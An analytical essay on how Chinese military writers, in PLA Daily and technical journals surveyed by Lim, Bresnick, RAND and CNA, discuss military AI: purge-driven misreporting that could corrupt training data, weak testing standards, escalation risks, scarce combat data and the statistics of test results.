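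A search for one message also leaves the opposite message uncounted. Lim reports almost no support in the newspaper for the idea that AI could stand in for weak officers, but Takagi found contributors in 2023 who expected AI to surpass most commanders and dominate battlefield decisions. Both findings can be true, since a writer may expect a machine to plan better than a general and still want the general to be responsible for the result. Showing how one-sided the newspaper has been would require a second count, of writers who expect the commander's decision to become a formality.

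In Lim's corpus, arguments for human command based on commanders and battlefields outnumber those based on party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against reading too much into this, because in the PLA a defence of professional responsibility can also protect the officer corps from political interference.

Events abroad also affect the counts. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an uptick in PLA commentary on American use of AI in war, which would raise any count of AI articles for that spring. Central planning may affect the counts too. In January 2026 Xi signed regulations on military theory work, which took effect on 1 March. They cover development plans, annual plans, registration and evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026). If a theme becomes more common after that date, that may be because planners asked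 for it.

*PLA Daily* prints only what its editors approve, so Lim treats the repeated message as evidence of "institutional commitment" and makes no claim about what officers privately believe. A position that editors have approved for more than eight years is unlikely to be one editor's whim. But editorial approval also means that the 153 articles are not independent opinions, and if the writers were following one approved formula, the articles are closer to a single opinion.

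### The connection no article makes

Lim's most original finding is that the newspaper omits one risk to military AI. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may pass upward only what the leadership wants to hear, and that AI systems will then absorb the false reports. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Of the seven men who formed the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector, remain.

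Suppose a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 lorries are fit for use when only 70 are. Planning software that learns from this and similar reports recommends a move that needs 85 lorries. The staff see a precise figure, with no sign that an anxious officer made up part of it.

Lim applies the argument only to software that depends on human reporting, such as decision aids that use readiness assessments, logistics data or personnel records. Faulty reports have far less effect on software that learns mainly from sensors, such as targeting or undersea tracking systems. They would hardly affect a drone's ability to tell a lorry from a missile launcher.

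*PLA Daily* contributors write about both AI data quality and false reporting. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. The phrase 数据造假 (data fabrication) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Well over a hundred pieces mention both AI and data integrity, but Lim found none that connects the pressure to misreport under the purges with the data on which military AI depends. He tried several pairings of search terms, and the matches concerned civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation of data or technical flaws in datasets.

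Lim gives two possible explanations for this silence. The weaker one is that officers cannot publish the connection because doing so would blame Xi's own campaign for corrupting the data. In that case, their silence does not show whether they see the problem. The stronger one is that the institution has not recognised the connection. Lim accepts that open sources cannot settle which is right, and he bases his argument on the weaker explanation.

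The newspaper's silence is consistent with either reading, but other considerations favour the weaker one. Contributors understand each half of the problem, and the two are easy to connect, so it is hard to believe that nobody in the PLA has done so. In June 2026 the newspaper even carried the warning Liu reported about models that flatter their users, and subordinates who flatter commanders are a much more familiar danger. An officer who saw the connection might also hide it in a dry recommendation that staffs verify their data at the source. Bresnick would read that as veiled criticism, but a keyword search would probably count it as a mention of technical flaws.

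Lim goes too far when he extends his argument from the newspaper to the army. He writes that a military unable to name a problem in its press cannot work on it in its press, which is close to true by definition. He then concludes that the army cannot address the problem at all. That doesn't follow, because armies can discuss in closed meetings and internal reports what they would never print.

Editors sometimes let contributors describe the pressure to misreport, at least at low levels. On 14 August 2026, after Lim's corpus ends, a *PLA Daily* feature described a unit of the paramilitary People's Armed Police in Zhejiang province. During an exercise, jamming cut off a command post for nearly 20 minutes, and its side lost. A junior commander, Li Hong, wrote up the failure and pinned it to a public noticeboard. One soldier said units used to deal with such mistakes internally and did not report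 all of them upward. Others worried about awards and promotions. The unit's leaders then made the list of problems official, and within three months it had 48 entries, 35 of which the unit had crossed off as fixed.

The feature presents misreporting as a bad habit that good local leaders corrected, and it mentions neither AI nor the purges. It describes a fear of losing honours, which is much milder than a fear of arrest. Still, it shows that contributors can explain in print why soldiers hide failures, provided the cause lies in the unit and not in Beijing.

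### Rules against faked results

The leadership has acted against faked results without mentioning AI. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that, in Lim's account, warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025), which translates one of the targets as "fake combat capabilities", reports that the rules supplement the Communist Party's disciplinary regulations and took effect on 1 January 2026. *PLA Daily* did not publish the rules in full, so outsiders cannot check what counts as fabrication. In May 2026 the commission announced 26 further articles on supervising senior officers, again without publishing the exact text, according to The Straits Times' *China issues new rules to keep senior military officials in check*.

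A *PLA Daily* article, summarized by the Vietnamese news site Soha, listed cheating and fakery in exercises among the targets for discipline inspectors in 2026. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Yang Zhibin, who leads the Eastern Theater Command, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper in April that the PLA must root out "false war preparation". This campaign against fakery may explain much of the jump in mentions of data fabrication in the first half of 2026.

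The leadership probably would not forbid fabricated training results unless it thought units were fabricating them. The rules therefore lend some support to the American assumption about Chinese testing, since trials are of little use if the people running them invent the results. The rules also show that the leadership is trying to stop the practice, though outsiders cannot yet tell whether it has succeeded.

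Lim's argument holds only if officers fear reporting a bad result more than getting caught with a false good one. For this he relies on Rob Pierce, who predicted that the purges would bring scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye, who argued that officers had stopped sending honest assessments upward. Pierce's claim is a forecast, and neither analyst measures how many reports are false. Joel Wuthnow, in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, finds more support in officers' biographies for the view that most of the purges aim to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA and ready it for combat. If so, inspectors may punish faked results severely enough to make honesty safer. But an officer who doesn't know why a superior vanished may decide that any bad news is dangerous, whatever Xi's motive was.

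Xi has also built channels meant to bring him reliable information. Holly Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* describes them as part of the Chairman Responsibility System, the principle that the commission's chairman decides all major military questions. Lower bodies must request instructions and report back, inspectors check that they comply, and information services are supposed to verify and select the information sent up. Snape says outsiders may not know whether this works as intended. The system shows that the leadership treats false reporting as a problem to manage, even if no contributor to *PLA Daily* is allowed to name the purges as a cause.

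The disciplinary rules make that connection harder to publish. They forbid fake combat capabilities, but they also forbid "erroneous political remarks." An officer who wrote that fear of the purges was corrupting the PLA's data would be trying to help enforce the first ban and might be punished under the second.

False reporting could also harm the sensor-based systems that Lim considers fairly safe. *Peace Disease* (2026), by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists ways corruption might weaken the PLA, including falsified training certifications, fabricated maintenance books, falsified evaluation reports and poor quality control. None of these examples is specific to AI, but a drone that learned to recognise launchers from clean photographs must still pass a trial, and someone has to record the result. If that person records 95 correct identifications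 in 100 when the drone made 80, the report overstates the drone's accuracy even though its training data are sound.

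## Surveys of Chinese military journals

Two American surveys cover the specialist journals in which Chinese engineers and military academics discuss the faults of AI. One covers 2020 to 2022 and the other January 2024 to July 2025. Both found that Chinese experts worry about data and machine errors. Their findings differ on whether the experts worry that military AI could start a war or make one harder to stop.

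### Fifty-nine articles on obstacles

CSET surveyed Chinese military writing on AI as early as 2020, but Bresnick's June 2024 study appears to be the first large survey of what Chinese experts think is holding their own armed forces back. He searched the titles and abstracts of articles from 2020 to 2022 in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of Chinese journals, for pairs of terms such as "weapon" and "artificial intelligence". He then checked every title and abstract for relevance and read the remaining 130 articles in full. Of these, 59 discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI and related technologies.

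The remaining 71 articles, more than half of the total, don't discuss such barriers. A reader who sees only the articles that do would overestimate how often Chinese experts write about problems.

PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 articles and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the rest came from the defence industry. Over three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. For each article, Bresnick recorded the faults the authors saw in current technology, the difficulties they expected and the remedies they proposed.

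Most of the authors believe the United States is ahead in military AI. Two authors from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote in 2021 that China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Authors who believe their army is behind have a reason to urge speed as well as care. Bresnick cites only one author who explicitly calls for caution in applying military AI, in an article about the American military's targeting process.

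### Doubts about the technology

Bresnick groups the doubts about trustworthiness under six headings, with 20 examples between them. The table condenses them.

| Property | Examples | What the Chinese authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Machine learning is a black box, which limits trust in it and holds back its development. Opaque algorithms are risky in nuclear command and early warning. |
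| Predictability | 4 | Neural networks make autonomous weapons less predictable, which raises the risk of accidents. |
| Reliability | 3 | Poor reliability makes AI harder to use in war, and in weapons it could make war between great powers more likely. |
| Controllability | 2 | Military AI needs restrictions. People may be unable to control it fully, which could endanger society. |
| Robustness and security | 2 | AI remains vulnerable, and adversarial examples can deceive neural networks. |
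| Bias | 1 | Algorithms are biased, especially those for image recognition. |

The number of examples does not measure how common each worry is, because one example may rest on three articles and another on one. The study's notes list the sources for each example. A single 2020 article by Zeng Zilin, on the US Army's efforts to adopt AI, supports five of the 20 examples, including both on robustness. An article on American militarization of AI is the only source for the fear that unreliable weapons could lead to war between great powers. Seven of the 20 examples cite at least one article whose title shows that it is about American or Russian forces.

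Some of these authors may be using a foreign army to raise a problem that they also see at home, while others may only be reporting an American debate to Chinese readers. Bresnick classes most of the trust problems as common to all militaries rather than specific to China. The articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists understand the weaknesses of machine learning, but weaker evidence about the condition of any Chinese system.

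Both examples on controllability come from articles on law, one about crimes involving AI weapons and the other about how the laws of war should regulate them. The technical articles in the sample deal mostly with whether a system works, while lawyers give more attention to whether anyone can stop it. A drone maker who followed only the technical articles might improve target recognition but overlook the abort switch.

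Translation makes the categories even harder to separate. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so an author who calls for a 安全 test of a drone may want it tested for accident risks or for vulnerability to hackers. Bresnick decided from context which English word to use.

### Complaints about standards and testing

The complaints about standards and testing are the most relevant to the American assumption that China tests its military AI less. A standard here is an agreed specification, such as a common data format or method of measuring accuracy. Without one, if a maker reports that its drone identifies 95% of launchers and a rival reports 90%, the two may have tested on different pictures, and the buyer cannot tell which drone is better.

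The articles Bresnick surveyed describe standards for intelligent weapons as still at an early stage. They report that standards are lacking for data collection and management, unmanned surface and underwater vessels, and intelligent support equipment. One article on unmanned systems at sea says they are being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Systems built this way may not work together, which is a problem for the PLA because it expects to win future wars by linking sensors, weapons and command posts into one network.

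The authors agree that test and evaluation is essential to trust in intelligent weapons, and some then list what stands in the way:

- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in war, so no evaluation is complete.
- The tests can themselves cause accidents.
- Tests cost a great deal.
- China lacks standards for testing and evaluating intelligent weapons.
- Nobody has a good way to measure how intelligent a system is, which makes it hard to trust.

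The writers' proposals are more detailed than their complaints, probably because testing had only recently become a subject of interest. They ask for testing standards for drone swarms, human-machine teams and brain-computer interfaces, frameworks for simulating algorithms and weapons, and dedicated facilities for unmanned equipment. Some want every party, from device makers to network suppliers and end users, to test its own product before anyone connects it to the rest. Bresnick adds that a drone must pass trials alone and then as part of a swarm. A drone that misidentifies one lorry in 500 may be acceptable alone, but if it passes the error to 50 others that act on its report, the whole swarm may attack the lorry.

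Bresnick concludes that weak standards and scarce testing resources are among the most serious threats to the PLA's plans, but his evidence is narrower than that. Twelve of the 59 articles support his discussion of testing, and only five of those support the complaints. The objections that nobody can test for every situation, or measure a machine's intelligence, would apply equally in the United States. The lack of standards is the complaint that could show a Chinese weakness, but much of the evidence for it comes from a November 2020 article by Xu Chenhua. Xu was proposing a framework of standards for intelligent weapons, and so had some reason to stress that no adequate one existed.

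Still, several authors wrote independently that the rules for testing were missing or immature, and they had no obvious reason to invent the problem. If they were right, the PLA was less able to test its AI properly in 2020 to 2022 than it wanted to be, which fits the American assumption. Bresnick does not systematically compare China with the United States, so this does not show that the PLA was less able than the American military. The same authors also asked for stricter testing, which counts against the idea that Chinese experts are indifferent to it.

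### What military researchers wrote in 2024 and 2025

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 100 articles for the research organisation RAND. They used 16 journals published by PLA bodies or popular with PLA researchers, along with the publications of one college at the National University of Defense Technology. They also searched *PLA Daily* and state television. The total includes news and commentary pieces, so the number of journal articles is smaller. The survey covers January 2024 to July 2025, after ChatGPT had made language models a military subject, whereas the period Bresnick surveyed ended a month after ChatGPT appeared.

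Most of the research that Wang and colleagues found aims to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They also found worries, which they sort into three groups: too little data and inadequate algorithms, commanders who understand AI poorly, and weaknesses that AI itself introduces.

Essays in *PLA Daily* often say that a human must decide, but journal authors also worry about whether commanders have the skills to do so. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users have to ask a model the right questions, know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. Other authors propose a standard curriculum, a library of worked examples of people and machines performing tasks together, and incentives for officers who acquire the skills. Some want the software to change how it presents options according to who is reading them and how uncertain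 the situation is. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, grasp their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Officers with these weaknesses would struggle to catch a machine's mistakes, so human judgment is a less dependable safeguard than the newspaper essays suggest.

The new weaknesses that researchers list include backdoors in AI software and enemy attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI needs. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are. Others fear that an enemy will feed the PLA's systems false signals, maps and videos. Some worry about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Some expect AI to make errors that no person would make and that staff may miss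 because they cannot imagine them. A 2024 article warned of "information cocoons", the term that a *PLA Daily* writer applied to flattering models in June 2026.

Testing is not one of the three groups, although the framework for rating vulnerabilities is a kind of evaluation and another article describes a platform for sharing equipment test data. This does not show that the complaints in Bresnick's sample had been settled, because Wang and colleagues were looking mainly at how the PLA wants to use AI, while Bresnick was looking for obstacles.

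They found little about four dangers that Western specialists often discuss: the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability, escalation and "uncontrolled AI agency", meaning AI that acts outside human control. They also found no PLA work devoted to making military AI politically reliable, while civilian authorities were regulating the content AI may generate. They suggest the PLA may take political reliability for granted.

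### Why the surveys disagree about escalation

Bresnick, by contrast, reports that most of the authors he cites think emerging technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. His note for this claim names two articles, so readers cannot confirm from the report that most of the authors hold this view.

His search partly explains the result. Of the seven pairs of terms he lists, six combine AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. An article with "strategic stability" in its abstract will almost certainly discuss what could upset it. The seventh pair, "weapon" and "artificial intelligence", is much broader, however, and probably brought in most of the sample. Only six of the 59 titles mention nuclear weapons or strategic stability. (The appendix also contains a slip.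 The Chinese terms printed beside "nuclear weapons" are those for "deterrence". It probably made little difference, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon".)

Wang and colleagues surveyed 16 journals, including *Acta Armamentarii*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. None of the titles suggests a journal of strategy, law or international relations. An engineer who has found a better way to recognise radar jamming has no reason to discuss nuclear crises when writing about it. Wang and colleagues built the list by "snowballing", using earlier finds to identify more journals, and they defend it as representative because the research matches the PLA's stated aim of improving its kill chains. That match supports their findings on kill chains, but it cannot show that PLA authors are silent on subjects they would write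 about in other publications.

Many of the articles that Bresnick cites on escalation appeared in such journals, including *Foreign Affairs Review*, *Journal of International Security Studies* and *Global Review*. But one article he cites, on AI in American and Russian nuclear weapon systems, appeared in 2022 in a command-systems journal that is also on RAND's list. A technical journal could therefore publish on the subject, at least when the weapons were foreign.

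Wang and colleagues' comparison with the West is also uneven, because it sets Chinese engineering journals beside Western literature on AI risk written largely by specialists in that risk. An American journal of missile guidance would probably contain almost as little about escalation. A fair comparison would match Chinese engineers and strategists with their Western counterparts.

An earlier survey helps to separate the effect of the search terms from the effect of who wrote the articles. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), written for CNA, an American defence research organisation, examines 52 articles. The search used only the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", neither of which favours articles about nuclear crises. *PLA Daily* supplied 69% of the articles, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote over a quarter.

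| Survey | Period | Material | How the researchers chose it | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | October 2017 to December 2020 | 52 articles, mostly from *PLA Daily* | Two general phrases about AI in war | Some authors expect first strikes and more frequent war |
| Bresnick | 2020 to 2022 | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles | Seven pairs of terms, six on deterrence, nuclear weapons or stability | Most of the cited authors see a danger |
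| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | 16 journals, plus searches of news media | Little discussion |

Some writers in the CNA survey expected cheap robots to make war more likely by reducing casualties and expense. Others thought AI would help weak states take on strong ones, or give terrorists new means of attack. A few disagreed, comparing the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear war. These articles came from outlets that the PLA, the party or the government controls, so Chinese military writers were already discussing escalation before 2021.

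But many of the references to first strikes were not warnings. One writer praised the ability to strike first as the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Another described autonomous weapons lying in ambush across several domains before a surprise attack. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek a first-strike advantage against the United States. A survey therefore has to record whether each article that mentions first strikes expresses fear or enthusiasm, because a simple count would combine the two.

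In the CNA survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that China may not "be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the American military. The articles they surveyed cannot show whether this is true, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge that newspaper writers often give technical questions little space. But in November 2019, before any of the journal articles Bresnick collected were published, two researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in *PLA Daily* that the PLA should develop ways to test and verify its data.

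Human-machine teaming is one of the most common themes in the CNA articles, appearing in 34 of the 52. Most authors want people to keep some control, and one calls total autonomy for machines a disaster for the human race. A minority expect machines eventually to replace people in combat. One author seems to want the strictest control, over every step from observation to action, but the footnote cites a 1998 book chapter about overseas Chinese. This is evidently a citation error, and it prevents readers from checking that author's position.

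### Whether PLA authors worry less than civilians

Wang and colleagues note that Chinese experts outside the military have discussed the neglected dangers. None of the three surveys breaks down concern about escalation by author affiliation, so the idea that officers worry less about it than professors do can only be checked against individual cases.

Bresnick identifies Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who wrote a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs Review*, as PLA affiliates. He cites their article on the dangers that AI will harm strategic stability and that loss of control will cause escalation. It is also his only source for the danger that overreliance on AI will cause inadvertent escalation. A Zhang Huang also co-wrote an essay that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite on first strikes and the likelihood of war. If this is the same person, a small group of authors may account for a good part of what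 both surveys found.

The RAND study includes a 2024 warning by Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology that AI weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Wang and colleagues place this warning under the danger that China's adversaries will adopt AI. That is reasonable, because Shi and colleagues blame a rival's weapons and not the PLA's, but theirs is still a military argument about how AI could make war more likely. In January 2025, within the period RAND covered, Rong and Hu argued in *PLA Daily* that artificial general intelligence favours the attacker and that people may lose control of it. Takagi found that contributors to the same newspaper in 2023 feared that weapons might strike first when nobody had intended a war.

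These cases show that PLA authors write about escalation, but not that they do so as often as civilians. The two groups are hard to compare mainly because they publish in different places. Suppose that both raise escalation in half of their strategy articles and none of their engineering articles. If PLA authors write 80 engineering articles for every 20 on strategy, and civilians write the reverse, escalation will appear in 10 of every 100 PLA articles and 40 of every 100 civilian ones. PLA authors will seem much less worried, even though an officer and a professor writing on the same subject are equally likely to mention escalation. A better test would compare articles from the same strategy journals in the same years and record each author's employer. Rereading Bresnick's 20 PLA articles and 12 civilian ones would be a start.

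Wang and colleagues say they cannot determine why the subject is so rare in their sample. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest or fail to appreciate the risk, that the discussion may take place in classified or internal journals, or that the PLA may leave it to civilian specialists. A general failure to appreciate the risk is hard to reconcile with Rong and Hu's article. Its publication also shows that the subject is not completely banned, though an officer might still have to keep quiet about a particular Chinese weapon. The choice of journals for the sample is a simpler explanation than any of the three and may be enough.

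Both surveys have other acknowledged limits. Bresnick's database may miss newer and more specialised journals, and he left out complaints about operational concepts and personnel. Wang and colleagues often had only an abstract or a summary, where a short warning at the end of an article would not appear. They also caution that journal research may differ from what units do. Secrecy about the newest systems limits both surveys.

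Self-censorship, which Bresnick also acknowledges, would distort a comparison between officers and civilians. An officer probably risks more than a professor by writing that a Chinese weapon could start a war by accident. If officers mentioned escalation less often than civilians in the same journals, part of the gap would reflect that risk and not a difference in how worried they were.

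## Engineers on scarce data, simulation and deception

Many of the technical complaints in Chinese military journals stem from a shortage of good data. Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples and test it on others it has not seen, so an army with few records of real combat has trouble both building the software and finding out whether it works. Bresnick, and separately Wang and colleagues, found this complaint in the articles they surveyed.

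### Why good examples are scarce

Some of the PLA's data are on paper. Writing about naval gunnery in 2020, Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military seldom digitizes such records. A model that corrects a gun's aim would need the range, the wind, the ship's roll and the point of impact for every round. If a sailor logs these in a notebook, someone has to type them up before software can learn from them, and copying can introduce mistakes. Engineers working for another fleet may never see the notebook.

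Digital records can be just as hard to obtain. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang wrote in 2021 that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and does not let other units or suppliers see what it has. A company training a drone to recognise launchers might pay to stage photographs that an air force unit already has. Shared data may also be hard to combine. In their work on unmanned equipment at sea, Guo Yong-jin and Ju Hong-bin found that combining radar, electro-optical and sonar readings was still difficult. Dong Ming, writing in PLA Daily in 2021, asked for a single data standard and better databases of past exercises, but only for logistics.

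Li Bo-xia, Hang Feng, Li Qi-feng and Zheng Ming-xin wrote in 2022 that sensors and weapons generate more data, in more formats, than anyone can process in real time, but that China lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons because it has fought no war in over four decades. A patrol drone, for example, may film an empty road for ten hours and a hostile launcher for ten seconds, if at all. Leng Xinyu, a writer on international law, wrote that military systems also produce far less data than civilian ones. A carmaker can collect data from its cars every day, while an army may fire a particular missile only a few times a year.

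Exercises supply some of the missing data, but Li Bo-xia and colleagues noted that they lack the scale and intensity of combat, as did Li Longmei and Jia Zhenzhen in an article on electromagnetic equipment. A system trained on exercise data may therefore behave differently in war. In a typical exercise, friendly lorries stand in for enemy ones, none are burned, and jamming stays within safe limits. A drone trained in these conditions becomes good at recognising friendly lorries on a familiar range.

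War would supply the missing examples, but many would be hard to use. Training examples usually need labels that give the correct answer, and Li Bo-xia and colleagues point out that the confusion of modern combat and the enemy's deceptions make it hard to label battle data credibly. Suppose a drone films a strike on what looks like a launcher. The vehicle burns, the operator records a launcher destroyed, and the film goes into the training set with that label. If the vehicle was a plywood decoy, the film teaches the model to identify plywood decoys as launchers, and the deception will work better next time. In an exercise, the umpires know which vehicles were real, but here nobody can check because the wreck is on ground the enemy holds.

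The more recent papers describe the data shortage in particular settings. Wang and colleagues cite Ling Feng on the sea, where sensors work poorly and datasets of the underwater environment are missing, and Xian Yong and co-authors on complex air combat. For the general claim that kill chains lack real-world data, Wang and colleagues cite a review whose title concerns robots that run on large models, not weapons. The shortage is probably real, but that review is weak evidence that weapons engineers are complaining about it.

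American forces have data problems too, as the Defense Department acknowledges in its AI strategy. The United States has fought far more often than China since 1979, but mostly against enemies without modern air defences or strong jamming. Data from those wars would be much more useful for training a drone to find a pickup truck in a desert than for a war with China. The lack of combat data is a larger handicap for the PLA, but both militaries would have to guess at what a war between them would look like.

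The shortage of data also gives engineers a reason to field systems early. Wang and colleagues judge that the best way to get the missing data is to use AI systems in real conditions, in exercises or in combat. If so, a developer may want to give troops an unreliable drone because their use of it will show how to improve it. This is a better argument for the American assumption about China than any supposed indifference to error. Early fielding need not be reckless, since a unit can collect pictures with a drone that has no authority to strike. But troops may start to rely on the drone before the engineers have finished learning from it.

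### Remedies for small datasets

Engineers might need a drone that can find an enemy launcher but have only 200 photographs of it. Chinese authors propose several ways around this kind of data shortage. Most of them extend what the PLA already knows without adding new observations of an enemy, so they fail where that knowledge is wrong.

Engineers could simulate more data by building a digital launcher and generating thousands of pictures of it in different light and weather. Chen Qian and Wei Feiming, writing on the final homing stage of a missile's flight, and Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, writing on missile seekers, called for research along these lines. But a simulator includes only what its builders thought of. If they left out launchers under painted nets, the drone will not have been trained to recognize one. The model may also learn quirks of the simulator, such as shadows that are always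 too sharp, and make mistakes with real shadows. Li Bo-xia and colleagues add that simulations are slow and expensive.

Simulation plays a larger role when software has to learn how to act as well as what to recognise. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yong Yuchen, Li Ziyu and Dong Qi on close air combat between groups of drones as an example of using virtual data. The drones learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and a scoring rule rewards the successful ones. A simulated fighter can fly more combats in a night than a pilot does in a career, but the software learns to beat the simulated opponent. If the simulator lets an aircraft turn slightly tighter than physics allows, the software will learn to depend on that turn.

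Data augmentation is a cheaper way to enlarge a dataset. Engineers flip, crop, darken or blur existing photographs, and making 50 variants of each turns 200 photographs into 10,000. The model can learn to recognize a launcher at dusk this way, but it cannot learn what the back of the vehicle looks like if all 200 photographs show the front. The 10,000 pictures still show only 200 scenes, so reporting the larger number overstates the evidence.

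Transfer learning starts with a model already trained on a similar task. A model trained on millions of civilian photographs has learned to detect edges, wheels and shadows, so engineers may need only the 200 launcher pictures to adapt it. Zeng Zilin recommended this method in 2020, as did Chen and Wei in 2022. It fails when the two tasks differ more than they seem to. Radar images, for instance, record echoes from metal surfaces and contain none of the colours a photographic model relies on. The launcher model also inherits any fault in the civilian one, including any that an enemy put there.

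Small-sample learning aims to learn more from each example. Bresnick mentions one version, Bayesian program learning, which treats an object as the result of a short series of steps. Given one handwritten letter, the software works out which pen strokes probably made it, then recognises the same strokes in other handwriting. A launcher also has parts, such as a cab, a chassis and a tube, but a net can hide them all. Labelling errors also matter more in small sets. One decoy mislabelled as a launcher is 5% of a set of 20 pictures but 0.05% of a set of 2,000. Shi Songhao and Wang Xiaodan published a related method for recognising targets in small sets of radar images in the *Journal of Air Force Engineering University* in 2024, so military researchers were still working on the problem.

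Li Bo-xia and colleagues suggest using parallel systems to prepare algorithms for unfamiliar environments. In Chinese automation research, a parallel system is usually an artificial copy that runs beside the real one. Engineers experiment on the copy, apply the results to the real system, and use readings from the real system to correct the copy. In an article on logistics, Dong Ming called for something similar, using digital twins of supply needs and stocks. Readings taken in peacetime, though, only make the copy a better model of an army that is not fighting. In war, jamming may cut off the readings, or the enemy may falsify them, in which case the corrections will make the copy less accurate.

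Zeng and Xu Chenhua propose adding human knowledge, for example through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that software can search. The graph might record that a launcher travels with a reloading vehicle and moves at night. The drone's software could then flag a "launcher" sitting alone in a field at noon as a possible decoy. Knowledge of physics works well because it holds whatever the enemy does. Water always absorbs red light, for example, and an engineer can build that fact into software that cleans up underwater pictures. Knowledge of tactics is less reliable, because the enemy can change its habits or send a reloading vehicle along with the decoys, and most of the experts who supply the tactical facts have never fought a war.

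Qian and Sheng propose bringing in commercial firms to process data, which they expect to cut costs and improve quality. These firms can digitize the gunnery notebooks and fix inconsistent formats, but they have no more wartime images than the navy does.

### What a clean test record shows

The shortage of examples also limits what a test can prove. Suppose a drone fails a trial when it classifies a lorry as a launcher, and call its true failure rate p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If it does, testers can find the 95% upper bound on p by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

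| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 10 trials a day | Chance that a drone that errs once in 500 gets this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 days | 94% |
| 300 | about 1% | 30 days | 55% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 300 days | 0.2% |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many trials. An army in a hurry could save nine months by stopping at 300 trials and accepting a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. One failure in those 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

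These figures hold only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the drone will work. Suppose exercises reproduce only 40% of the scenes it will meet in war. The other 60% involve snow, smoke or netted trailers, and there it errs one time in ten. After 3,000 clean trials, the familiar scenes add at most 0.04 percentage points to the wartime failure rate, while the unfamiliar ones add 6. The drone's wartime failure rate is therefore about 60 times the bound of 0.1%. The last 2,700 trials cut the maximum contribution of the familiar scenes from 0.4 points to 0.04 but left the other 6 unchanged. Just 30 trials with netted trailers would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure.

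Exercises also tend to break the assumption that trials are independent. If the drone makes 3,000 passes over the same 30 lorries on the same range, and its software gives the same answer about a lorry every time, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Augmented pictures have the same problem, since 50 versions of one photograph are not 50 independent trials.

Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang are right that no evaluation can cover every scenario. Testers can still look for the scenarios most likely to break the software, but it is hard to know which ones those are. Hu Jianxin, writing on the same page of PLA Daily as Dong, predicted that advanced weapons would make shocks in war more frequent and urged commanders to train for the most extreme cases they could imagine. One of his examples is a weather weapon that causes earthquakes, which no army is known to have.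 Testers who relied on imagination alone could test the wrong scenarios.

Liu Jinjun, a third contributor to that page, criticized the PLA's habit of judging its own development by expert scores. He wanted it to use repeated simulated battles instead, based on real battlefields, real data and objective rules. This would be a better method if the real data existed. Without them, the simulation's assumptions have to come from expert opinion, which is harder to notice there than in explicit scores.

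Ning and Hu want standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, which would make suppliers' scores comparable. But a supplier that knew the test images could tune its software to them and score higher without the software performing any better in war. The office would have to keep some of the images secret and replace them as enemy equipment changed.

The Chinese authors offer little evidence of how well any system performs. Bresnick reports no accuracy rates from the articles he surveyed. In *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (2026), Sun Bolin, a major general who once headed the Academy of Military Sciences' institute of military operations research, gives a trial result, but for an American system. Sun writes that machine-learning models at the US military's Joint Munitions Command made 27,300 predictions of ammunition demand and were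 right 74% of the time, against 25% for the existing system. Sun took the figures from an American newspaper, *Stars and Stripes*, and does not explain what counted as a correct prediction. Peacetime demand follows training calendars, so a model that predicts it well could still be badly wrong in the first week of a war.

### Fooling the software

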